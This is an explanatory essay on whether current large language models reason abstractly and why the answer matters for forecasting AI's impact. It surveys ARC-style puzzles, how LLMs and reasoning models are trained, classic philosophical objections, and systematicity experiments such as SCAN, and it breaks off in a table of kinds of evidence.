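# Whether current AI systems can reason abstractly, and why the answer matters for forecasting the impact of AI

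## What abstract reasoning is and how current AI systems work

Abstract reasoning means drawing conclusions from rules or relations that hold regardless of the particular things they concern. For example, if every A is a B and every B is a C, then every A is a C, whether the letters stand for whales or invoices. Researchers disagree about whether current artificial intelligence (AI) systems do anything like this or only reproduce, with adjustments, patterns from their training data. The dispute centres on large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and it matters for forecasting how much those systems are likely to change work and science.

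In the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth College workshop that gave AI its name, John McCarthy and his colleagues said they wanted to find out how to make machines "form abstractions and concepts". Mitchell (2021) quoted that line in *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* and judged that no AI system at the time came close to forming abstractions as people do. Nearly all the systems now in dispute are newer than that judgment, but her account of the ability itself is still sound.

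Abstraction means forming or using an idea that covers many cases because it leaves out the details that differ between them. The psychologists Gentner and Hoyos define it as "decreasing the specificity (and thereby increasing the scope) of a concept", a definition that appears in *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025). Mitchell's example is the bridge. Someone who knows about bridges over rivers can also understand a bridge loan, the bridge of a song and a bridge across the gender gap. The idea these share is roughly that of a thing that joins two sides across a gap, without the water, steel or traffic.

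### Applying a rule, inferring a rule, forming a concept

The term "abstract reasoning" covers at least three abilities, which people who argue about AI often confuse. The first is applying a known rule. Someone who has learned to convert Celsius to Fahrenheit can do it for a temperature nobody has ever asked about, and so can a pocket calculator. The second, inferring a rule from examples, is harder. Shown that 2 goes to 5, 3 to 7 and 10 to 21, most people work out "double it and add one" without being told. They already know how to double and add, and only the combination is new. The third is forming a new concept, which requires an idea the solver didn't already have, as when mathematicians began to treat zero as a number.

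A system can show one of these abilities without another. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave o3, a 2025 OpenAI model, 480 small grid puzzles as images and let it run computer code. For 40.0 per cent of the puzzles, o3 stated the rule the designers intended, but it produced the correct grid for only 29.2 per cent. On about a fifth of the puzzles it gave the intended rule but a wrong grid, partly because it misread the images.

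*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes abstraction within a task, which means finding what a few examples share, from abstraction across tasks, which means connecting puzzles that have quite different rules. One of its puzzles requires recolouring lines inside a container, and another requires deleting coloured cells that lie between two lines. Both involve the concept of containment. A solver could get both right with two separate rules without connecting them, so correct answers on single puzzles are weak evidence that it has grasped the wider concept.

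Deduction, induction and analogy are older names for types of inference. Deduction derives what must be true if the premises are true. Induction infers a general rule from particular cases, which support the rule but cannot guarantee it. Analogy applies a pattern of relations from one situation to another. For example, Mitchell discusses this letter puzzle: if abc changes to abd, what does ppqqrrss change to? Anyone who answers ppqqrrtt has treated each pair of letters as a single letter.

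### A puzzle worked by hand

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), since renamed ARC-AGI-1. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the unstated rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies that rule to a new grid. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, 2023) introduced a simpler set of puzzles grouped by concept, such as "inside and outside". The example below is invented but follows the pattern of a ConceptARC puzzle. Each digit stands for a colour, such as 0 for the black background, 2 for red and 7 for orange. Testers normally show people the colours and give AI systems the digits.

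```
Demonstration 1       Demonstration 2       Test
input     output      input     output      input     output
2 2 0     0 0 0       0 3 3     0 0 0       0 8 8     ? ? ?
0 0 0     0 0 0       0 0 0     0 0 0       0 0 0     ? ? ?
0 7 7     0 7 7       9 9 0     9 9 0       5 5 0     ? ? ?
0 0 0     0 0 0       0 0 0     0 0 0       0 0 0     ? ? ?
4 4 0     0 0 0       0 1 1     0 0 0       0 6 6     ? ? ?
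```

Most people would see three bars in each input and propose the rule "remove the top and bottom object". This rule removes the red and yellow bars in demonstration 1, leaving the orange one, and the green and blue bars in demonstration 2, leaving the brown one. The rule "delete the two shapes with the lowest numbers" ignores position but also reproduces both outputs exactly. The numbers are 2, 7 and 4 in demonstration 1, so the 7 stays, and 3, 9 and 1 in demonstration 2, so the 9 stays. The two rules give different outputs on the test grid. The object rule deletes the 8s and 6s and leaves the 5s in the middle row, while the number rule deletes the 5s and 6s and leaves the 8s at the top.

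Both rules are abstractions because each leaves something out. The object rule leaves out colour and keeps position, while the number rule does the reverse. But the number rule depends on an arbitrary colour code. If red were numbered 9 and orange 1, the picture would look the same to a person and the object rule would still work, but the number rule would fail on demonstration 1.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a version of the rival rule when Beger and colleagues tested it on the original puzzle. Its rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by colour number, and remove the first two. (In the invented grids every shape has two cells, so only the colour numbers matter.) This rule fitted the demonstrations but produced the wrong test grid. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 gave the intended rule, while o3 proposed deleting all the smallest objects, which did not fit even the demonstrations.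 These are single responses and don't show that any model has a fixed strategy. In a smaller repeat experiment, each model gave the same type of rule three times in a row on only a little over half of the puzzles.

Any two demonstrations fit indefinitely many rules, so logic alone doesn't make the object rule the right one, and a solver needs some prior leaning towards a few of them. Chollet designed ARC around core knowledge, the basic notions people have very early in life, such as objects, number and simple geometry, together with a preference for simple combinations of them. He took the idea from the developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke. Her list also includes agents with goals, as Mitchell's *Why the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus is interesting and important for AI* explains, but Chollet left those out. People apply the notion of an object to the grid without effort, while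 a system trained mostly on text may have other leanings. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that people given only the digits might also have other leanings, and that nobody has tested this.

Chollet limited what a solver needs to know because he meant to measure fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, rather than stored knowledge and practised skills. Naming the capital of Mongolia, for example, requires stored knowledge. Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test from the 1930s in which the test-taker picks the figure that completes a three-by-three pattern, is supposed to measure fluid intelligence. The distinction is hard to apply to an LLM because its training material is so large that outsiders can seldom be sure which problems are unfamiliar to it.

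A similar idea underlies one definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which broadly means AI with roughly the range of human intellectual ability, though definitions differ. ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI tests, defines AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) as the ability to acquire any skill that a person can, as efficiently as a person can. A system could pass every existing professional examination and still not meet this definition.

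### How an LLM produces an answer

An LLM is a neural network that its developers train to predict text and then, usually, to follow instructions. The network consists of layers of simple calculating units, and the connections between them have adjustable strengths, called weights. In the main stage, pre-training, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This process repeats for billions or trillions of examples. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). To produce an answer, the network generates one token, adds it to the text and starts again.

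Developers then post-train the network using example answers and reinforcement learning, which means rewarding some outputs and penalising others. The reward may depend on what people prefer or, in mathematics and coding, on an automatic check of the result.

The safety report describes the layers as turning their input into progressively more abstract features. These features emerge in training, and nobody writes the rules of grammar or arithmetic into the weights. We cannot tell from the training objective alone whether any of the features amounts to an idea such as "object" or "between". Weights that implemented addition would predict sums better than weights that stored a long list of them, but a long enough list would also do quite well.

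A reasoning model is an LLM that its developers have trained further, largely by reward for correct results, to write out intermediate steps before it answers. The intermediate text is the chain of thought. The Chinese company DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, published a recipe in detail. For each question with a checkable answer, the training program drew 16 attempts from the model. An attempt earned one reward for a correct final answer and another for setting out its reasoning and its answer in the required format. What the reasoning contained earned nothing. The program then scored each attempt against the others in its group:

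advantage = (reward of the attempt − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

A positive advantage makes text of that kind more likely in future and a negative one makes it less likely. Suppose that 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and count only the reward for correctness, 1 or 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. A rare success therefore moves the weights more than a common failure does. During the training of one model, R1-Zero, accuracy on the 2024 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. The responses also grew longer, with more checking and more fresh starts, although this stage of training included no worked solutions to copy. (The pre-training text may well have contained some.)

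This training method requires answers that can be checked automatically, which is probably one reason reasoning models have improved most in mathematics and coding. Developers disclose little about how they train their strongest current models, so *DeepSeek-R1* is a guide to the general method but not to its current details.

Testers usually run a model inside a harness, software that determines what the model remembers and which tools it can use during a test. The model's weights do not change from one request to the next, so anything it needs to remember has to be in the text or other data that the harness passes to it. A test score therefore reflects both the model and the harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows how much the harness can affect the score. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games without instructions. The official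 harness discarded the private reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol after every move, and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI's researchers kept the reasoning and summarised the record when it grew too long, and the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI had an obvious interest in the higher figure, but ARC Prize found a gap in the same direction for the later GPT-6 Astra, whose best scores were 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another.

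### Reasoning, humanlike reasoning and consciousness

Whether a system reasons is a separate question from whether it reasons as people do, and IBM Research's *How close are we to real AI reasoning?* lists them separately among the topics of an interview with the computer scientist Francesca Rossi. Gemini's answer to the grid puzzle shows the difference. Gemini gave a general rule that fitted every example, so it inferred a rule in the ordinary sense, but few people would have thought of that rule. Beger and colleagues call such rules unintended rather than incorrect, and add that reasoning unlike ours can be welcome, for instance in finding new patterns in protein sequences. To estimate what a system can do, we mainly need to know whether it reasons. Whether it reasons as people do matters more for guessing where it will fail and whether anyone will be able to follow its explanations.

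Consciousness, which means having any experience at all, is also a separate matter. A system might infer rules without experiencing anything, and newborn babies presumably have experiences even though they can't solve grid puzzles. Puzzle scores and mathematical proofs don't measure consciousness, and we can assess what AI systems can do without considering it.

Forecasters care about abstraction because a system that handles only familiar cases would have less impact than one that also handles new ones. The limited system could still take over a lot of work, since much work is routine, but people would have to deal with the exceptions, and each new field would need its own training data. A system that could handle cases unlike any in its training could move into research and into jobs it had not been prepared for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, with evidence up to December 2025,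 called the abilities of AI systems "jagged" and listed unusual problems among their difficulties. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes a case from 2026 in which the two models treated unfamiliar games as Tetris, Frogger or Breakout and wasted moves as a result. Newer models do far better on the same set of games. Forecasters would like to know whether these models have gained a general ability or a larger stock of familiar cases, and some people think questions about AI's social effects are premature until that is known.

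## Arguments that machines cannot think abstractly in principle

If an argument could show that no machine will ever think abstractly, forecasters would have little need for test scores. People have argued for this conclusion since the 1840s. Their arguments differ in whether they predict what machines will be unable to do, which matters for forecasting. Some people argue that machines will fail at particular tasks, a claim anyone can check against what machines do. Others accept that a machine might do everything a person does, and deny only that it would be thinking.

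### Lovelace's objection

In the 1840s Ada Lovelace wrote about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed. The engine, she wrote, "has no pretensions to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. The mathematician Alan Turing took up her remark a century later. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) called it Lady Lovelace's objection and replied to several versions of it. Applied to abstract thought, the objection runs as follows:

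1. A computer does only what its program makes it do.
2. Whoever writes a program already knows what it will do.
3. Forming an abstract idea means arriving at something that nobody supplied.
4. Therefore a computer cannot form an abstract idea.

Premise 2 is the weakest. Turing thought people accept it because they assume that anyone who knows a fact also knows everything that follows from it, which nobody does. For example, the rules of chess fit on a page, and people who know them perfectly still lose. Turing had also put a small program on the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to study the replies and predict the next.

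Turing's surprise at what machines do doesn't prove much, since a roulette wheel also surprises people without having ideas. He expected critics to say that the surprise came from a creative act of his own and was no credit to the machine. His discussion of learning is a better reply. He suggested writing a program that imitates a child's mind, rather than an adult's, and then educating it, partly with rewards and punishments. Its teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside".

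That fairly describes how developers make LLMs. They write the training procedure, but not the rules that end up in the weights. For example, DeepSeek-AI never rewarded R1-Zero for checking its work, yet the model checked its work more and more. So premise 2 is false for systems that learn.

Premise 3, that an abstract idea must owe nothing to anyone else, is too strict. Turing asked who could be certain that their "original work" was not simply the result of teaching or of following well-known general principles. A standard that disqualifies LLMs because they learned from human text would also disqualify most mathematicians.

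A weaker version of the objection still stands, which is that a machine trained on human work will never get far beyond that work. This claim can be tested. Turing compared minds to piles of nuclear fuel. In a small pile, a neutron from outside sets off a disturbance that dies away, but in a large enough pile the disturbance keeps growing. He thought most human minds are like the small pile, because an idea presented to them produces less than one idea in reply. A few are like the large pile, and in them one idea can lead to a whole theory. Turing left open whether a machine could be like that, and he admitted he had no convincing positive arguments for his own view. The obvious place to look for an answer is in new mathematical results produced by machines.

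Turing also thought that so many people felt sure there were things machines could never do because they had generalised from the thousands of machines they had seen, each built for one narrow purpose. Many of the limits they noticed came from the tiny storage of machines at the time. People who judge today's systems by the chatbots of 2023 risk the same mistake.

Another objection that Turing considered comes from mathematical logic. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent and sufficiently powerful logical system contains statements it can neither prove nor disprove. Turing proved a related result about computers, that for every machine there are yes-or-no questions it will answer wrongly or never answer. One such question is whether a second machine, suitably related to the first, will ever answer "yes" to anything. Those who raise the objection add that the human mind has no such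 limit. As Turing pointed out, nobody has proved this, and people often give wrong answers too. The physicist Roger Penrose has nevertheless used Gödel's theorem to argue that computation cannot account for consciousness, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*. Even if the objection were sound, it would guarantee failure only on questions built to defeat a particular machine, and few jobs depend on answering such questions.

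### The Chinese room

In *Minds, brains, and programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) argued that a program could give all the right answers and still understand nothing. He imagined himself shut in a room with piles of Chinese text, which he can't read, and a rulebook in English. He uses the rules to choose which characters to send out in response to those that come in, identifying every character purely by its shape. He doesn't know that the incoming papers contain stories and questions about them, or that the people outside take his replies for those of a native speaker.

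Searle had a real program in mind. Roger Schank's group at Yale had written software that answered questions about things a story left unsaid. Given a story about a man who is served a burnt hamburger and storms out of the restaurant without paying, it could answer that he had not eaten the hamburger. Some AI researchers said that such a program literally understood the story. Searle called this position strong AI, and the Stanford Encyclopedia sets out his argument against it in roughly these steps:

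1. If running the right program is enough for understanding Chinese, then anyone who runs that program comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run the program and still not understand Chinese.
3. Therefore running the right program is not enough for understanding Chinese.

Most critics accept premise 2 and attack premise 1, because it assumes that any understanding must belong to the person who carries out the steps. According to the systems reply, Searle is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook, the stored text and the scratch paper. The whole system might understand Chinese even though he doesn't, just as a Chinese speaker understandsChinese even though no single neuron in their brain does.

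Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the entire system, and he still wouldn't know the Chinese word for hamburger. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosophers David Cole and Ned Block replied that the result would be more like two people in one head. Cole imagined someone asking the room personal questions in Chinese, such as "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers would express beliefs and memories that came from the program, not from Searle, and he wouldn't know what they were. So Searle's failure to understand Chinese doesn't show that nothing in the room understands it.

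Searle thought the systems reply begged the question. He said the only reason to believe in a second mind is that the answers are good, and the dispute is about whether good answers are enough. He added that his stomach also processes information at some level of description, but nobody thinks it understands anything. His complaint is reasonable because the systems reply gives no independent reason to think that the room understands, though it does show that Searle hasn't proved his conclusion.

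Searle's Chinese room argument puts no limit on what a machine can do, which is the more important point for a forecaster. Searle assumed that the room answers perfectly, and a room that gave bad answers would not be an example of what he was describing, so no test score could count against his argument. He also wrote that he had no objection to "weak AI", the use of computers as tools for studying the mind.

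In another reply, researchers at Berkeley and MIT asked Searle about a program that simulated every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle said that this would not be enough for understanding either, since a man could copy the same pattern by opening and closing valves in a huge set of water pipes, and neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese. But a perfect simulation would presumably say whatever the Chinese speaker would have said. The argument therefore applies equally to an LLM, a 1970s story program and a flawless software copy of a human brain, so we can't use it to tell which of them would be useful.

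Searle thought that brains are machines that think, and that an artificial device with the same causal powers could think too. He denied only that running a program could be sufficient for thinking by itself.

On the definition used so far, abstract reasoning does not require understanding in Searle's sense. Someone who has no idea what the letters stand for can still infer from "every A is a B" and "every B is a C" that every A is a C, because the inference depends only on its form. The man in the room does something close to this. A stricter definition could also require a grasp of what the conclusions are about. Searle's argument, if sound, would then show that no program reasons simply by running, but this would not make a program's conclusions any less correct or useful.

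Other critics conceded that a computer shut in a room understands nothing, but proposed putting it in a robot with cameras and arms so that it could connect the word "hamburger" with hamburgers. Searle replied that the camera would only deliver more symbols to the man inside. People who now say that AI systems need "world models" are making a different argument, though it may sound similar, because they expect systems without such models to give worse answers.

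### Systematicity

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn made an argument that bears on what neural networks can do. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, they attacked connectionism, the theory that the mind is a neural network at the level that psychology describes. They started from a property they called systematicity, which means that anyone who can think one thought can also think the thoughts made by recombining its parts. For example, anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John.

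Fodor and Pylyshyn compared this with learning a language from a phrase book. A tourist might memorise the sentence for "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" and have no idea how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers are never in that position, and Fodor and Pylyshyn were willing to bet that most animals aren't either. They thought it would be very odd to find an animal that could learn to pick the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle, but could never learn to pick the one in which the triangle is larger.

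Their argument can be put in four steps:

1. Thought is systematic.
2. The best explanation is that the mind builds thoughts out of reusable parts, and that its processes respond to how the parts are arranged.
3. A neural network has no such arrangement of parts unless someone uses it to implement a symbol system.
4. Therefore a neural network can explain systematic thought only by implementing a symbol system.

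A small example shows the difficulty behind premise 3. Suppose a network represents "John loves Mary" by switching on three units, labelled *John-agent*, *loves* and *Mary-patient*. To represent "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally", it switches on three more: *Bill-agent*, *hates* and *Sally-patient*. The same six units would also represent "John hates Mary and Bill loves Sally", because nothing records who is doing what to whom. More specific units, such as one for John as the lover of Mary, would remove this ambiguity, but the network would need about as many units as there are sentences. A unit for John as lover would also have no built-in connection to a unit for John as beloved, so a network could have one without the other.

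Critics attacked several of the premises. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, pointed out that many connectionists had already tried to represent structure in networks, so premise 3 misdescribed the field. Paul Smolensky, a connectionist, doubted that the parts of a thought keep a fixed meaning. He argued that a network's representation of coffee would vary with context, such as whether the coffee appears with a can, a tree or a man. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that if turtles are slower than rabbits, and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, we can infer that turtles are slower than Ferraris only if "slower than" means the same thing each time. This is a good reply for inferences of that kind, although much everyday thinking may be looser.

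The argument is also incomplete as a prediction of AI's limits. Fodor and Pylyshyn objected that network architectures permit "punctate minds", which have a scatter of unrelated abilities. But permitting such minds doesn't make them inevitable, and a network might become systematic through training.

*Systematicity redux* presents the challenge as a dilemma. Connectionism fails as a theory of the mind if it can't explain systematicity, and it offers no alternative to the symbolic theory if it explains systematicity by implementing a symbol system. Either outcome is a serious problem for a connectionist psychologist, but the second doesn't matter to a forecaster, because a network that implements a symbol system can do whatever the symbol system does. Fodor and Pylyshyn themselves said that a network could implement a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Researchers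 have since reported some symbol-like mechanisms inside trained models.

One of their supporting arguments has also lost some force. They observed that adding tape gives a Turing machine more memory without changing its program, whereas giving a network more memory means adding units, which changes the network itself. But a reasoning model writes out intermediate steps and reads them back. This chain of thought works rather like extra tape, within the limit on how much text the model can take in, and it doesn't change the weights.

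### SCAN and the 2023 meta-learning study

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni turned the dispute into an experiment. Their test, SCAN, appeared in *Generalization without systematicity* (2017), which they published formally in 2018. A network receives a short command in simplified English and has to produce the matching sequence of actions. The hardest part works roughly like this:

```
Training      walk          ->  WALK
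              walk twice    ->  WALK WALK
              run twice     ->  RUN RUN
              jump          ->  JUMP
Test          jump twice    ->  ?
```

The networks' training data included "jump" only by itself, while the other verbs appeared in various combinations. Anyone who understands "twice" will answer "jump twice" with JUMP JUMP.

Lake and Baroni split the commands into training and test sets in three ways: at random, with the longer action sequences reserved for the test, and with the combinations containing "jump" reserved for the test. They tested recurrent networks, an older type that reads a sentence one word at a time and carries forward a running summary. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) reports that the networks were almost perfect on the random split and did very badly on the other two. A researcher who looked only at the random split would have concluded that the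 networks had mastered the language.

Lake and Baroni thought the failure also mattered in practice. A person who learns a new adjective, "daxy", can immediately use it in any number of sentences. A network without that ability has to be trained on the word in many combinations, which would help explain why networks needed so much training data.

*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argued that SCAN does not necessarily measure strong generalisation. The networks that failed the test had also learned a pattern that was true of their training data, where "jump" occurs only by itself. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) blamed the failure on the networks memorising biases of this kind. The network it introduced, which handles word order and word meaning separately, did much better than other recurrent networks. The failure therefore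 came from particular designs trained on particular data.

Before either of these papers appeared, João Loula, Baroni and Lake had tried a different version of the test in *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018). The networks had already learned how words such as "jump", "around" and "right" combine with others, and only had to put them together in a new way, as in "jump around right". They generalised considerably more than in the earlier test, but still failed where the task called for a systematic rule. Convolutional networks, which process neighbouring words together, later did better than recurrent ones on SCAN. *Compositionality decomposed* adds that the convolutional networks' errors followed no pattern, which suggests they had not fully mastered any of the rules.

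Five years after SCAN, Lake and Baroni (2023) reported a success in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*. They trained a standard type of network by meta-learning, in which a network practises many small tasks instead of a single one, so that it gets better at learning a new task from a few examples. Their version, called MLC, had the network practise combining known parts in new ways. In ICREA's *Can neural networks learn fast, like children do?*, Baroni gives the example of a network that knows "twice" and then meets the new verb "to tiktok". It can immediately understand "to tiktok twice". The networks tested on SCAN had failed at this same kind of step.

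Lake and Baroni compared seven models with people. The purely symbolic models were perfectly systematic but too rigid to match human answers, while the ordinary neural networks were flexible but unsystematic. Only MLC was as systematic and as flexible as people. According to a New York University news release by James Devitt, MLC did as well as the human participants, and in some cases better, and both outscored ChatGPT and GPT-4. The poor fit of the symbolic models suggests that people are less strictly systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn's first premise implies.

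Lake and Baroni said that they had met Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 challenge, and Baroni later wrote that the result set off a wide debate. A defender of Fodor and Pylyshyn could reply that they never denied that a network could be made systematic, and were asking why every human mind is. MLC is systematic because its designers trained it to be, and different training would have produced a network with gaps. This reply defends the theory about human minds, but it doesn't show that networks can't reason systematically. The experiment is strong evidence that they can, at least within the kind of task they have practised.

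The study is weaker evidence about LLMs, because MLC was trained specifically for the task and GPT-4 was not. GPT-4 also came out in March 2023 and is several generations old. Baroni said at the time that LLMs still struggled to combine familiar parts in new ways but had improved in recent years. Even so, the systematicity argument has been more useful to engineers than any other philosophical argument against thinking machines, because it gave them a specific test to run.

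### What Marcus and LeCun say LLMs lack

The best-known objections to LLMs today come from Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has argued about networks and systematic rules since the 1990s, and Yann LeCun, who worked on AI at Meta until 2025. Both think that LLMs lack a proper world model, meaning an internal representation of what exists and how it behaves, which a system can use to work out what would happen next. Their shared argument is roughly this:

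1. Reasoning reliably about new situations requires a world model.
2. Training a network to predict text does not produce an adequate one.
3. Therefore LLMs will not reason reliably about new situations, however large developers make them.

Marcus and LeCun disagree about what a world model is. Marcus thinks it must contain explicit, structured knowledge about time, space, causes, people and objects, which a program can look up directly. He set out this view in *Marcus weighs in (mostly) for LeCun*, written after LeCun left Meta. He wants "neurosymbolic" systems, in which neural networks recognise patterns and symbolic programs plan and reason. LeCun's approach, Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), trains a network to predict a condensed description of what is missing from its input, ignoring much of the detail. Marcus sympathises with the aim but thinks the result is another opaque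 network, poorly suited to reasoning. In *Yann LeCun, longtime critic of neurosymbolic approaches, changes teams*, he reported that LeCun had since joined a company whose plans looked neurosymbolic to him, though he was interpreting a company announcement and LeCun may see it differently.

The argument depends mostly on premise 2, that predicting text cannot produce an adequate world model, and this premise is the hardest to defend from first principles. A network that represented how objects move would predict some sentences better than one that did not. As with addition, we can't tell from the training objective alone whether LLMs have learned such a representation.

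Unlike Searle's argument, this one has a conclusion that people can check. Marcus wrote in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* (2026) that LLMs have "persistent weaknesses around planning, reasoning and generalization". He pointed to Apple's 2025 experiments with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that involves moving a stack of discs between pegs without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Models that solved it with a few discs failed when there were more.

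Marcus also cited a 2026 study from Tufts University that tested a version of the puzzle with blocks on vision-language-action models, relatives of LLMs that take in images and instructions and control a robot's movements. With three blocks, a hybrid of neural networks and a symbolic planner succeeded 95 per cent of the time, while the best of the purely neural models managed 34 per cent. With four blocks, a version none of the systems had been trained on, the hybrid succeeded 78 per cent of the time and the neural models never finished. The hybrid also used nearly two orders of magnitude less energy.

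These large differences support Marcus's claim that a planner helps with planning, but they are weaker evidence about LLMs in general. The Tower of Hanoi has exact rules and a known solution, so it suits a symbolic planner unusually well, and a robot-control model differs from a reasoning model that can work through a problem in text. Marcus has also complained that LLMs are no substitute for conventional algorithms, for instance at chess. This is true, but it is also true of people, who can think abstractly, so it doesn't show that LLMs can't.

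The usual reply to both men is that the current approach keeps working. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* found little hard evidence in 2026 that making models bigger was about to stop improving them, though it also described prominent researchers leaving the large companies to try something else. A more specific reply cites GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of unfamiliar games without instructions. Neither reply refutes what LeCun said before he left Meta, that nobody would reach human-level AI "just by scaling LLMs", because developers now do a good deal besides scaling. They train models on problems with checkable answers, let them run code, and build harnesses that manage their memory.

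Marcus's claim has a similar problem, because it is unclear which systems count as hybrids. When Beger and colleagues let o3 write and run programs, a neural network was using a symbolic tool. If that makes o3 a hybrid, successes of this kind support Marcus, and if it doesn't, they count against him. His prediction can be properly tested only if he says beforehand which systems it covers.

In a small 2026 project, Case and Danger compared the two approaches more directly. Their paper, *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, describes a solver for ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to the original grid puzzles, that uses no neural network. The solver searches for short programs that reproduce the demonstrations, and it solved 13.33 per cent of the public puzzles at a tiny fraction of a cent each. Combined with the neural system that won the previous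 year's contest, it scored 31.53 per cent on the contest leaderboard, which they reported as better than either system alone. The work is self-published, and the contest's hardware limits exclude the largest models. The result suggests that symbolic search finds some rules that a small neural network misses, but Case and Danger say explicitly that they do not want the field to return to symbols alone.

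## What would count as evidence: performance and competence

Arguments from principle can't settle what machines can do, so the evidence has to come from tests, and a test score can overstate or understate an ability. Psychologists distinguish performance, a person's score on a test, from competence, the general ability the test is meant to measure. A pupil who has memorised the answers to an algebra test may get full marks without being able to solve a new equation. Another pupil who can solve any equation may fail because they forgot their glasses.

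The cognitive scientist Chaz Firestone applied this distinction to comparisons between people and machines in 2020. Beger and colleagues cite him among several researchers who want AI evaluators to make the distinction, and complain that most studies report accuracy and assume that it reflects ability. A score describes how a system answered questions that testers have already asked, so forecasters need to know about competence to predict how it will handle new ones.

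Comparing machines with people raises further problems. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski et al., 2021) describes a case in which human bias affected how researchers interpreted a machine's results. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter et al., 2022) notes that an algorithm can repeat a task many times without tiring and has only the skills its training gave it, whereas people bring other knowledge to the task.

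### Block's lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block (1981) defended the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it. He made his case with an imaginary machine, developing an idea that John McCarthy had mentioned in passing in 1956. Take every possible one-hour typed conversation between a judge and a machine. Keep those in which the machine's side reads like the words of a sensible person, and store them in a table. Whenever the judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins exactly as this one has, and sends the next line. The argument is then:

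1. For an hour, the machine would reply to anything as sensibly as an intelligent person.
2. It would do so only by looking up lines that its makers had stored.
3. Looking up stored lines is not intelligence.
4. Therefore sensible replies, even to every possible question, are not enough for intelligence.

Block claimed that some kinds of processing are not intelligent, not that only one kind is. Unlike Searle, he accepted that a program could think if it worked in the right way. Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but says that its conversation shows this, not its inner workings. He compares it to a man who recites romantic poetry to a woman while someone else whispers him the lines. Even on this view, a tester who saw only the words would have trouble telling whose they were.

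The table would be too large to build. Suppose the judge chooses from only 1,000 possible remarks at each turn, and the hour has room for 30 turns. The table then needs 1,000³⁰, or 10⁹⁰, conversations. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so there wouldn't be enough even at one atom per conversation. This doesn't refute Block, who was asking what intelligence is and needed only a machine that could exist in principle. But the size matters for judging real machines, which have limited memory. If one replies sensibly to a vast range of unpredictable questions, it can't have stored all the replies, so it must be using something that many of the questions have in common.

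This reasoning depends on how many questions the tester could have asked. Someone conversing freely with a machine can choose from an astronomical number of possible conversations, while a tester using a published list of 480 puzzles has only 480 to choose from. An LLM has ample room to store the answers to that many ARC-style puzzles, which would take up less than half a megabyte even if every grid had the maximum size of 30 by 30 cells. Right answers to a public test are therefore much weaker evidence than right answers to questions the tester has just made up.

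We also can't tell from the limit on memory which common feature of the questions the machine is using. It might be the idea the tester had in mind or a shortcut, a pattern that gives right answers on the test without that idea. Gemini's rule about colour numbers was such a shortcut, and it took very little memory.

As with the Chinese room, a forecaster needn't care whether a complete version of Block's table is intelligent. But an incomplete table works only on the cases its makers stored, and its score on those cases doesn't show that it will fail on the rest.

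### Five kinds of evidence

Researchers have looked for competence in five main ways.

| Evidence | What would support competence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Novel tasks | The model solves problems that people wrote after its training and that differ from those it practised. | The model succeeds on public problems and fails on new ones of similar difficulty. |
| Altered tasks | The score stays the same when testers change names, colours or symbols but not the rule. | The score falls after changes that make no difference to the rule. |
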